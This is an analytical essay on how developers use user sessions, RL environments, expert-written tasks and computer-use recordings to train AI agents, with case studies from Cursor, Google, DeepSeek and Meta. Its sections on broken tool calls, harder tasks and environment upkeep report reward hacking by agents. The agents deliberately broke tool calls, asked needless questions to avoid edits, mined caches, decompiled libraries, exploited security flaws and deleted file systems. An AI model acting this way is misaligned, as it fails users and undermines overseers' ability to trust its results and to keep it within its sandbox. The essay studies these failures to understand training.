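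The starting acceptance rate of 25.7% came from a model that Tencent had fine-tuned on ordinary static data. The rate, measured monthly, rose to 35.7% over five months, but the paper doesn't describe a control group that kept the old model throughout. Some of the rise may have come from programmers getting used to the tool, or from Tencent improving other parts of it.

The acceptance rate grew by 39%, but the share of all code that the model wrote rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. If programmers produced the same amount of code overall, the model contributed about 9% more code and must therefore have proposed about a fifth less. In the test on outside users, acceptance rose by half, but the model's share of the code rose only from 36.1% to 40.6%. Much of Echo's gain, like Tab's, probably comes from shorter or less frequent suggestions.

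In their offline test, Dong and colleagues measured BLEU, a score for how closely a text matches a reference, rather than acceptance. Scores rose with the number of Python samples and showed no sign of levelling off, apart from some outliers that they attribute to unstable training. But the reference answers came from real usage, so a model could raise its score partly by picking up the programmers' habits. The experiment doesn't show whether acceptance would have kept rising too.

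### Google's trial of a customised agent

Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed trial in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*. They continued training Gemini models on about a trillion tokens of Google's internal engineering data. In September 2025, they randomly assigned 29,000 Google developers to the customised model or the ordinary one for seven working days, without telling them which they had. Most use was agentic. With the customised model, developers needed 23.1% fewer iterations per turn and accepted 4.5% more of the proposed code blocks. The code they accepted was 16.8% more likely to survive into the final submission.

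These are large gains for a trial of this size, but logs of people using AI made up only part of the data. The rest included code, review comments, documentation, bug reports and timelines of engineers' work. The logs were used mainly in fine-tuning, after people had checked them, and the trial didn't test their effect separately.

A company can get a reliable score from ordinary records of work. Google's editor logs each change, so Kini and colleagues looked for times when a program failed to build and later built successfully, and treated the changes in between as the fix. This produced millions of examples without having to interpret a user's mood, although a successful build doesn't prove that the program does the right thing.

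The customised model's advantage seems to come mostly from knowledge of Google. The ordinary model needed many more turns to get internal build rules and imports right. On public tests, the customised model scored 5% higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, but 16% lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. One weakness of the trial is that some developers in the control group were comparing the ordinary model with the customised one they had used before. They noticed that their model had become worse and looked for ways to switch back.

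### Real-time RL on Composer

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains Composer, its agent model, on live sessions. Cursor serves a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, to users. It collects billions of tokens from their sessions, turns their reactions into rewards and uses these to update the model's weights. It then runs the updated model on its test suites, including CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. Each cycle takes about five hours. The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained, but the rewards are noisy, so each update still needs a large batch.

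Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The post doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test, the number of updates it covered or a margin of error, so the precision of these figures is unclear. It also doesn't specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 60% of edits persisted before, the new figure would be 61.4% in the first case and 62.3% in the second. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) note in *REAP* that online A/B tests of coding agents take weeks. More than 30 five-hour cycles fit in one week, so Cursor can hardly have tested each checkpoint this way before releasing it.

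The figures are hard to interpret even if they are exact. Faster answers alone might make users less irritated. An agent can also raise the share of its edits that persist by attempting fewer difficult edits, and the post doesn't report how many edits each group received. The measures probably resemble the rewards used in training, so they are better evidence that the method works as intended than that the agent can do harder tasks. The post gives no results by task length.

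Still, training on live sessions avoids a problem with simulated ones. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment, and that it behaves differently there than in production.

Cursor still uses the method. According to an August 2026 copy of one of its pages, it ships improved checkpoints several times a day, but the page gives no new trial results. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits that model's gains to larger-scale training, more complex RL environments and new learning methods. No newer trial with results measured on users seems to have come out in the second half of 2026.

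### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Jackson and colleagues report two cases where Composer learned to exploit its reward in production.

Cursor originally discarded examples in which its agent, Composer, called a tool incorrectly. A normal attempt that failed received a negative reward, while a broken call received nothing, so training led Composer to make broken calls on purpose on tasks where it was likely to fail. A score of zero for doing nothing is useful in Tab, where the user can keep typing, but an agent that does nothing has let the user down. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

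In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Agents on long tasks need to know when to ask, and here a reward based on real users taught the model to ask too often.

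Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in real-time RL but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the cheating. Real users will complain if their work isn't done, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher is better by definition.

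Most of the argument depends on that "if". Cursor discovered the questions because it was watching the editing rate, and both fixes required engineers to find a flaw in the reward. Complaints can expose cheating that users notice and dislike, but they are much less useful against faults that users like, such as GPT-4o's flattery, or can't see, such as a refund that the agent never issued.

Users could also manipulate the reward, a weakness that simulated environments don't have. A commenter on Hacker News asked whether a small group could repeatedly choose a malicious software package until the model began recommending it to others. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to Cursor.

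### What acceptance measures

Users sometimes accept a suggestion because fixing it would be more work. Another Hacker News commenter pointed out that such cases would teach a model to write code close enough to right that nobody bothers to correct it.

Acceptance rates also depend on which suggestions a model makes. GitHub originally trained Copilot to get the highest acceptance rate possible. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub explains that this can favour many short, simple suggestions, so it began to count the characters that users accept and keep. But rewarding more text led an early version trained with RL to produce longer completions padded with comments, and GitHub had to add penalties for them.

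Acceptance can rise faster or slower than other measures. At Tencent, acceptance rose about four times as fast as the model's share of the code. In Google's trial, acceptance rose by 4.5% while survival rose by 16.8%, so a test based on acceptance alone would have missed most of the improvement. Google's Smart Paste feature adapts copied code to its new location, and only about 58% of the characters it generates remain after 30 minutes.

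Keeping suggested code until the next commit is a better sign of its quality than pressing Tab to accept it. Passing review is a better sign than either, and running for two months without causing an incident would be better still. But these signals arrive later, when other people have changed the code and the company may no longer be able to see it. The delay makes the signals hard to use in a loop that updates the model every few hours.

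### When the user returns hours later

At the time of Cursor's post, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. For longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to be "less frequent but also crisper".

User reactions could become much less frequent as tasks get longer. A batch of 5 billion tokens would contain reactions to 50,000 requests if each request used 100,000 tokens, but to only 500 tasks if each task used 10 million. Each reaction would then have to guide hundreds of actions instead of a few, making it harder to tell which actions deserve the credit or blame. Dong and colleagues expect the same difficulty if they extend Echo to work that lasts days or weeks.

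Clearer feedback could make up for some of this, since a programmer can run a finished feature but has to guess where a single edit will lead. But even clear feedback on the whole task seldom shows which step went wrong.

Delayed feedback can also make the data off-policy. If an agent finishes overnight and the user checks its work 16 hours after it started, Cursor's five-hour cycle will have replaced the model about three times. Small updates make this less serious, but the differences between models multiply over hundreds of steps. Cursor could slow the cycle, which would keep the data on-policy but give it fewer chances to improve the model, or accept older data and the errors that come with it.

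Code review can provide more detailed feedback on long tasks, because reviewers often point to the exact line that is wrong. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a production system that turns accepted review comments into written rules for the agent. The rules are stored in instruction files, so a team can keep them when it switches to another company's model. To use the same comments to improve its model for everyone, a company would still have to work out which ones apply outside that team.

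## What published training recipes say

Training on users' live reactions starts from an agent that already works well. Most of its skill comes from earlier stages, which several companies describe in technical reports. Cursor's account is especially useful because the company has so much usage data that it could have relied on it heavily.

### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor first chose among three open models, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, it ignored their scores as agents, because RL can change those drastically, and tested their underlying coding ability instead. For one test, Cursor searched the traces of earlier Composer models for moments when the agent had to read a library's source code or search the web, and wrote questions about what the agent hadn't known. Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% correctly, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek V3.2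 68.9%. DeepSeek did better on the other two tests, but Cursor chose Kimi, partly because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor used the traces here only for testing, but they helped it identify what a good model would need to know.

Cursor then continued Kimi's pretraining on mostly code. To test the effect of this stage, it gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each version through the same short SFT and the same RL run. The better a version could predict the text of Cursor's own code before RL, the higher its reward after a fixed number of RL steps. More pretraining on code therefore made RL more effective. The experiment doesn't show what usage data adds, because Cursor doesn't say whether the code it used included any.

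In the RL stage, the model made several attempts at each task and never trained on the same task twice. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, how concise it was and whether it followed good engineering practice. Cursor chose a mix of tasks that reflects the most common uses of its product, so its logs probably influenced the mix. It doesn't publish the number of tasks or their sources. Later in the run, Cursor picked hard tasks more often, using the number of turns and the amount of reasoning in the attempts as rough signs of difficulty.

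Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine. Cursor can save and copy the machine's entire state, including its memory, so it can reset the environment completely. The agent used the same kinds of tools as Cursor's customers, through a private copy of the production servers. To build such a copy, a company needs a product but not usage logs.

Cursor also trained Composer for tasks too long to fit in its context, the text it can take in at once. When the context fills up, Composer writes a summary and continues from that. The score for the finished task applies to everything Composer wrote, including the summaries. If a summary left out that refunds use the same rounding function as the checkout, and Composer then broke the refunds, training would make such a summary less likely. In the Copilot data, the few sessions that needed summaries used almost half of the tokens, so summarizing well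 matters for long work.

RL can raise a model's average score just by making it more reliable on tasks it could already solve, for example by taking it from two successes in eight attempts to six. The share of tasks solved at least once in a group of attempts rises mainly when the model starts solving tasks it almost always failed before. Both measures improved throughout Composer 2's RL, including on CursorBench tasks. This is better evidence of greater capability than the acceptance and survival rates from live trials.

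The overall gain over Kimi K2.5 varies a lot by test:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, self-reported | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2 scores 25 points higher than Kimi on CursorBench, whose tasks come from Cursor's engineers. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scores less than one point higher when Kimi runs in its own developers' setup. Composer 2 therefore improved most on work that resembles Cursor's own, though it also gained about 11 to 14 points on Terminal-Bench. These gains combine the effects of continued pretraining and RL. The recipe includes no rewards from live users.

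### Harder tasks for Composer 2.5 and Grok

Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same version of Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2. During RL, the model began to solve most of its practice tasks, and it learns nothing from a task when every attempt succeeds. Cursor therefore selected harder tasks and created new ones during training. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, though it hasn't published the number for either model.

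One way to make such a task is to have an agent remove a feature from a codebase with many tests while keeping everything else working. In the online shop, it might remove the code that handles refunds. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and the refund tests act as the grader. A company can get many tasks from one codebase this way, without any user requests. But the tests define exactly what the code must do, so these tasks give less practice in working out what a vague request means.

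They also give the model new ways to cheat. In one task, Composer found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a library. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools and says RL at this scale requires increasing care.

Composer's attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one final score gives little information about individual steps. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and still finishes the job, the mistake hardly affects its score. To correct such mistakes, Cursor inserts a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recalculates the model's probabilities. If the model gave the nonexistent tool a 30% chance without the hint and a 1% chance with it, training pushes the 30% towards 1%, for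 that turn only.

This is close to SDPO, which re-scores a chatbot's answer in light of the user's objection, but Cursor writes the hint itself, so it can correct a single step in a long task without waiting for a complaint. Complaints could still show which behaviour needs a hint. Cursor used the method for several behaviours, including coding style and communication, which are mostly matters of fit.

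Developers are much more open about using logs to train the successors to these models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained the model on data that included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", including records of developers working with agents. Cursor discusses this data separately from RL, so most of it was probably used in pretraining or midtraining. For RL, engineers specified problems and how to check solutions, and large groups of agents built, tested and refined the environments. Cursor says that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Many of the problems had to be too hard for even the leading models.

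Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports a larger base model and a longer RL run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. SpaceX had already bought Cursor in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November. Neither announcement separates the effect of the logs from the effects of the larger model and the new environments.

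### How DeepSeek turns sessions into tasks

The Chinese developer DeepSeek gives the clearest public description of a pipeline that turns usage into environments. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a task consists of a problem, an environment and a way to verify the result. Some of the coding tasks start from public GitHub repositories with enough stars. Others start from sessions in which DeepSeek's employees and outside partners used a coding agent. DeepSeek keeps the sessions that involve very complex work or in which the model did badly, and removes near-duplicates. Several agents then build each task:

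1. The first agent checks that the project runs in a container and that software can verify the result. It chooses a turn in the session, or a commit in the repository, as the starting point. It then designs several demanding pieces of work and lists what to check, including tests that fail now and must pass afterwards, and tests that pass now and must keep passing.
2. A second agent installs the necessary software, writes the tests and the task description, and tries out the result. It also removes anything that would give away the solution.
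3. Several other agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector agent reviews the environment and the attempts. It looks for errors, mismatches between the description and the tests, and opportunities to cheat.
5. If the inspector finds problems, a repair agent fixes them and adjusts any checks that are too easy or too hard. The task then goes through verification again.

If the programmer at the online shop had volunteered her session, the task could start just before she asked about the checkout test, and its checks could also cover refunds. The pipeline would turn one ambiguous record into a task that the model can attempt as often as necessary. DeepSeek also trains the model to construct better tasks, using difficulty and correctness as rewards, and rechecks each task whenever a new RL run uses it.

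For office work, DeepSeek starts from sessions that employees and partners voluntarily send back. It builds mock versions of the tools used in those sessions, which accept the same inputs, return outputs in the same format and follow the same rules. Employees also submit failures, and the pipeline reconstructs the tools, the user's behaviour and the conditions that caused the problem so that the model can practise on that weakness. A mock accounting system won't reproduce every change a customer has made to the real one over 15 years, but it lets the agent practise with an interface it couldn't otherwise use.

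DeepSeek's volunteer sessions are a good example of usage data contributing to capability on longer tasks without a huge log of public use. The volunteers are presumably far fewer than the people who use DeepSeek's products. Their sessions show where the model fails, and the pipeline turns those failures into repeatable tasks with a grader.

It is unclear how much the sessions add. DeepSeek kept its training algorithms essentially unchanged and credits better synthetic data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" in this stage. But the data include tasks from volunteers' sessions as well as from public repositories, and DeepSeek doesn't report separate results for the two. It would need to train a second model on the same number of tasks, all from public repositories, to measure what the sessions add. Its RL results show that scores keep rising with more training, and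 that allowing contexts of up to a million tokens helps further on very long tasks.

DeepSeek also trained the model inside other developers' harnesses, including several versions of Anthropic's Claude Code. A company can therefore train its model in a rival's product without the rival's usage logs, at least when it can run the harness.

The training environments need a lot of upkeep. DeepSeek's agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws, obtained answers through package servers and sometimes deleted the file system they were working in. DeepSeek now restricts what each sandbox can do and treats a crash that the agent causes as a failed attempt. DeepSeek's model still trails the largest models on scientific agent tasks that require expert knowledge. Sessions from DeepSeek's own staff may contain little of that work, so data from a broader group of users might help, but so might data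 from paid specialists.

### Recipes that start from public or synthetic tasks

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, built its environments from public programming work. *GLM-5* (2026) describes over 10,000 environments drawn from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. Z.ai collected pairs of bug reports and the pull requests that addressed them, filtered them with rules and language models, and used an automatic system to set up each project so that it runs. It also created synthetic command-line tasks and built an environment for making slides, which checks their layout.

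Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, has relied on synthetic data since at least 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes large-scale production of synthetic agent data, followed by RL in "real and synthetic environments". The real environments are working systems in which the model acts, not customer records. *Kimi K3* (2026) shifts the emphasis to longer tasks, with contexts of up to a million tokens and sandboxes that keep their state during long attempts. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* puts the number of sandboxes at 51 million. Research notes on *Kimi K3* describe nine specialist versions, each trained by RL for one domain and one level of effort, which Moonshot then distilled into a single model.

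Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, follows a similar plan. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how its KwaiKAT team trained separate specialist models in software engineering, web development, terminal work, web search and general tasks, then distilled them into one model. The team's system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. For an earlier version, the team collected traces by running its own early models inside production editors. This method provides real tools and realistic errors, but no reactions from customers. The team also trains the newer model to understand what users intend, so it evidently doesn't expect harder programming tasks alone to teach this.

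University researchers can also produce strong agents this way. *QUEST* (2026) trains models for deep research, which means searching for information and writing a report with citations, entirely on synthetic tasks generated using trees of grading criteria. The training combines midtraining, SFT and RL. Across eight benchmarks, its largest model had the best overall performance among recent open-weight agents (ones whose weights anyone can download) and came close to or beat some proprietary ones. SERA, the cheap method for specialising a model in one repository, doesn't need RL.

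These recipes differ in how directly they use records of people working with agents:

| Model | Source of RL tasks | How attempts are scored | Role of usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Not published | Correctness, concision and engineering practice | Probably influenced the mix of tasks |
| Composer 2.5 | Includes 25 times as many synthetic tasks | Tests, for the deleted features | None described |
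| Grok 4.5 | Engineers' problems, which agents turn into environments | Checks that the engineers specify | Trillions of tokens of training data |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Public repositories, volunteers' sessions and reported failures | Tests and other checks | Source of tasks and mock tools |
| GLM-5 | Public bug reports and pull requests, and synthetic tasks | Running the code, or checking the layout of slides | None in these environments |

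The table shows that even companies with usage data prefer built environments for RL. Where usage data appears, it serves mainly as background training text or as a source of tasks.

### When synthetic tasks are shorter than they look

A task with a long description doesn't necessarily take many steps. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) finds that the tasks a model solves in existing collections of synthetic terminal tasks take a median of only 5 to 9 turns. If each turn is one call to the model, that is fewer than the 15 calls in the median Copilot session. An agent could do very well on such tasks and still have little practice at following a plan over a hundred steps.

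The paper also presents 105 new tasks, most of which consist of six connected segments. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 of them, in a median of 45 turns. To check whether the new tasks require more steps, the researchers compared 35 of them with the original tasks from the same environments. On their measure of depth, 34 of the original tasks required 10 turns or fewer, including 26 that required only one. All 35 new tasks required at least 20. The researchers also merged the segments of 25 tasks into a single instruction to test whether dividing the tasks into segments had made them longer. Where the measured depth fell, it usually fell by only one level.

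Each new task cost about $1.08 to generate, not counting tests of its difficulty and depth. At least for terminal work, earlier collections therefore seem to be shallow because of how they were designed, which a developer can fix cheaply without user logs. Real sessions may still be a better guide to which long tasks people care about, since a six-part terminal exercise can be deep without resembling anything a customer would request.

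### What companies leave out

Companies have good reasons not to publish their most valuable methods. Cursor's report details how the company rounds numbers on its chips and sends updated weights between continents, but omits how many RL tasks it used and who wrote them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose even less about how they train their agents, and their public summaries don't give the proportion of usage data.

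A company's silence about usage data is hard to interpret. Cursor had a commercial reason to advertise its trillions of tokens, since they make its product look difficult to copy. Another company might avoid the subject because customers dislike having their work used for training. An open recipe can also benefit from usage data indirectly. A model built on another company's model, or trained on the answers of a stronger one as in SERA, may inherit skills that the earlier model learned from user data.

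Even a complete recipe would not show how much usage data adds. If a company reaches 60% on a hard benchmark without usage data, its recipe shows only that usage data isn't necessary for reaching 60%. The same training with usage data might also reach 60%, or it might reach 70%. Grok 4.5 was trained on a huge amount of Cursor's data, but there is no published version trained without it to compare against.

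The choice of tests may also hide some of the benefit of usage data. Public benchmarks tend to consist of detailed requests, and environments built for training probably do too, because it is easier to write a grader for a precise request. A model trained on synthetic tasks could therefore score well on public benchmarks and still handle the vague requests common in usage logs poorly. DeepSeek's pipeline might correct some of this weakness by reconstructing how users behaved when the model failed, but its coding benchmarks mostly test whether the finished program works.

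## What developers buy: environments, expert work and recorded computer use

Published training recipes rarely isolate the effect of usage data, but developers' spending offers another kind of evidence. If a company with millions of logged sessions still spends heavily on other training data, it probably believes its logs can't supply the same thing.

### What a task costs

The best public source on prices is Barber and Denain's series of interviews with people at environment startups, smaller AI companies and frontier labs. Buyers pay for environments and tasks, often together.

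| What the developer pays for | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Typical contract with a supplier | Six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use of an environment or task | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 |

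The last figure is an estimate by Mechanize, which sells environments for software engineering and benefits if buyers think training is expensive compared with tasks. Still, it helps explain why developers don't simply buy the cheapest tasks. If half of all $200 tasks are faulty, each good one costs $5,200, including the computing wasted on the bad ones. If only 5% of $2,000 tasks are faulty, each good one costs about $4,600.

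Faulty tasks are hard to avoid. One founder said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is the main obstacle to growth. A researcher worried that contractors might be using language models to write the tasks. A developer may also drop a good task once the model solves it in about 70% of attempts.

These prices put a rough limit on how much money logs can save. If a company like Cursor builds a task from a logged session instead of buying one for $2,000, it saves at most $2,000 of a total cost of $4,400, and it still has to build the grader and pay for the computing. The session is worth much more than that only if it leads to a better task than the company could have bought. This is plausible, since one researcher said that people who design tasks need to know how others use these tools.

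### Who is buying

The best-known figure in this market is the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly considered spending on RL environments. Barber and Denain cite it, as does TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*, but both rely on the same September 2025 report by The Information. That report described a discussion among Anthropic's leaders about spending over the following year, so it is weak evidence of what the company spent.

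Even so, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. By comparison, the Copilot data had 1.35 million sessions with about 100 or more model calls in a single week. A company with that much traffic has plenty of long sessions, so it must lack something else, such as a reliable grader or a starting point that the agent can return to.

Overall spending on training data is uncertain. *Feeding the machine*, an article from late 2025, gives a rough industry estimate of more than $10 billion a year, most of it from about five companies.

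The figures for individual suppliers are better, though most come from the suppliers themselves. Mercor, which recruits experts to train and test models, raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports that Mercor's chief executive claimed gross sales of $250 million in the latest month, or $3 billion at an annual rate. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million for the first half of the year, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models.

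Mercor passes on about two thirds of its revenue to the experts. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article published by Dagens PS in September, separately reports that Mercor pays experts more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If that is two thirds of revenue, the total is about $2.2 billion, which is plausible for a company whose revenue passed $2 billion in June and reached $3 billion by November.

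Companies that specialise in environments are much smaller. Halluminate, which builds simulated financial work, has nine employees and four leading American labs as customers, according to *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026). Halluminate's chief executive says its annualised revenue has passed $50 million, Inc. Russia reports. Other suppliers are also raising money, including Bespoke Labs, which raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), and Plato, which raised $16 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

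Expert work and environments are becoming harder to separate. Scale AI, an older data supplier, said in February that almost half of its new training-data projects involved RL environments. In July, Mercor agreed to buy Deeptune, an environment company that had raised $43 million four months earlier. Environments also depend on expert work, since a simulated bank is of little use until someone who has worked in a bank decides what the agent should do there.

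Halluminate's test of agents uses the kind of work that ordinary logs would rarely contain. Its 88 tasks are based on real private equity deals, with the identifying details removed, and people who work on such deals wrote and checked the tasks. In one, the agent has to amend a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings. The terms change along the way, so the agent must find the latest instructions and leave everything else alone. The best of seven leading models averaged 51%.

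### How expert work becomes training data

According to Kourabi and Patel, software engineers usually build the environment, and contractors from the relevant profession design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score an attempt. Contracts usually last at least three months. Some contractors also mark the model's answers and explain the errors.

According to Dagens PS, the experts write clinical cases, legal questions or maths problems that are hard enough to make the model fail, and then correct its answer. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for the supplier Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT then solves them in half an hour. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers.

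If the model fails every time, the task might be impossible. A second expert can check by attempting it without seeing the solution. A successful attempt that someone has verified from start to finish is called a gold trajectory, and the developer can use it for SFT. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs that are behind tend to prefer SFT to RL, because large RL systems are difficult to build and adding examples to an SFT mix is easy.

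Rubrics also help because they give partial credit, which lets RL work on tasks that the model can't yet finish. Suppose a rubric for the contract task gives 0.4 points for following the latest instructions, 0.3 for leaving the other clauses unchanged and 0.3 for correct figures. Three attempts score 0.3, 0.7 and 0. A pass-or-fail grader would fail all three, and the model would learn nothing from them. With the rubric, each attempt's weight is its score minus the average of 0.33, which gives about −0.03, +0.37 and −0.33, so training favours the second. However, the model may learn to satisfy the rubric's criteria without doing good work, especially if another model does the scoring.

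In Foody's example of training GLM 4.7 on corporate law, the $500,000 of computing power comes to about $280 for each of the 1,800 tasks, far below Mechanize's estimate of $2,400. At $200 to $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost between $360,000 and $3.6 million. Expert work was therefore probably the larger expense, and a company that could replace some of it with logs would save a significant amount.

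OpenAI has also sought work that experts have already done. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* summarises a Wired report that OpenAI and the supplier Handshake AI asked contractors for real examples from past or current jobs, including both the original request and the finished product, such as a presentation or a piece of code. OpenAI supplied a tool for removing private and proprietary information, but contractors still have to judge what a former employer would consider confidential.

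A ChatGPT log of the same job would contain the request and the model's draft, but often not the final version the client received, which is the part OpenAI is paying for. Unlike a recording, though, these examples don't show how the person made the slides.

### Recording people at their computers

The raw events in a recording of someone's work are too detailed to be useful, since moving the pointer to a button can produce hundreds of them. The developer merges these events into actions such as "click here" or "type this", and pairs each action with the screen just before it. The model receives the instruction, the earlier steps and the current screen, and learns to predict the next action. A recording of 20 steps gives 20 training examples.

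Developers have to use a screenshot from before the pointer started moving, because a pointer already resting on the right button reveals the answer. Many developers also have a language model write a short explanation of the intent behind each step.

The largest open experiment of this kind is probably OpenCUA, an academic project. In 2025 it released AgentNet, a collection of about 22,600 recorded tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, across more than 200 applications and websites. The project's agents improved as they trained on more recordings. The best of them completed about 45% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a standard test of computer use on which people score about 72%.

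Proprietary agents have done much better. OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, but it didn't publish how much recordings contributed to that score. Developers can also teach computer use with copies of websites. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them for its ChatGPT agent. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. The AgentNet tasks are fairly short, at roughly 20 steps each, so OpenCUA's results are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a day's work.

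Plain video is much more plentiful than recordings with keystrokes, but it doesn't show which keys the person pressed. In 2022, OpenAI trained a model to infer these missing actions in videos of the game Minecraft. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keystrokes and mouse actions, and the model was trained on these recordings to work out each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the result. OpenAI then used the model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a second model on that video to imitate the players.

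After further RL, the second model made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its ten-minute games, a task that takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. The same RL without the video training made almost no progress. Imitation raised the model's success rate enough for RL to start working. I know of no clearer published measurement of what recordings of people can add to a long task. However, the comparison model started with no training, while today's agents have already learned a great deal before RL, so recordings probably add less to them.

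User actions are harder to label from video in office software than in Minecraft. Copying a cell or saving a file with a keyboard shortcut may change almost nothing on the screen. To teach an agent these shortcuts, a developer needs a record of the keystrokes.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta's Model Capability Initiative began recording mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the work computers of employees in the United States, with occasional screenshots for context. According to International Business Times' *Meta Installs Software to Track US Employees' Mouse Movements and Keystrokes*, it covered a chosen list of work applications and websites, and Meta promised not to use the data to evaluate employees. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes the internal announcement, which said that models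 were good at coding and research but still struggled with things like "choosing from dropdowns and keyboard shortcuts".

Meta's billions of users mostly scroll, post and send messages in apps that Meta designed, so their logs don't show anyone moving figures from an email into a spreadsheet or switching between a code editor and a bug tracker. Meta's employees do this kind of work all day on computers that the company controls. TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents* reports that American companies generally only have to tell employees they are being monitored, while European rules are much stricter.

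Mark Zuckerberg gave another reason in a leaked recording. eWeek's *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs* reports that he said AI learns from "watching really smart people do things", and that he considered Meta's engineers better examples than outside contractors. The monitored software included Gmail, a code editor and Metamate, Meta's internal AI tool. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, also wanted agents to learn from the moments when a person had to step in. So part of the programme collected usage data in the ordinary sense, from a few tens of thousands of people at most.

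Employees objected strongly because they couldn't opt out at first and feared the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also expected the data to help replace them, a reasonable worry since Meta announced cuts of about 10% of its workforce the same week. By early June, more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

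Later that month, an engineer discovered that people across the company could read some of the data, including private conversations. Meta suspended the programme on 22 June, as The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports. Bosworth said a researcher had put the data in the wrong place and there had been no outside intrusion. The programme was still suspended in mid-September, and the petition had more than 1,800 signatures by then. Meta says that taking part will be optional if the programme returns. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), a late-October review of the coverage, found no change since September.

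It is unclear whether the recordings helped. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* relays two Business Insider accounts from July. A manager said Meta hadn't used the data to train its latest models, while Bosworth told staff it had been more useful than expected. Both could be true if Meta had only tried the data in experiments, but the company hasn't explained the difference.

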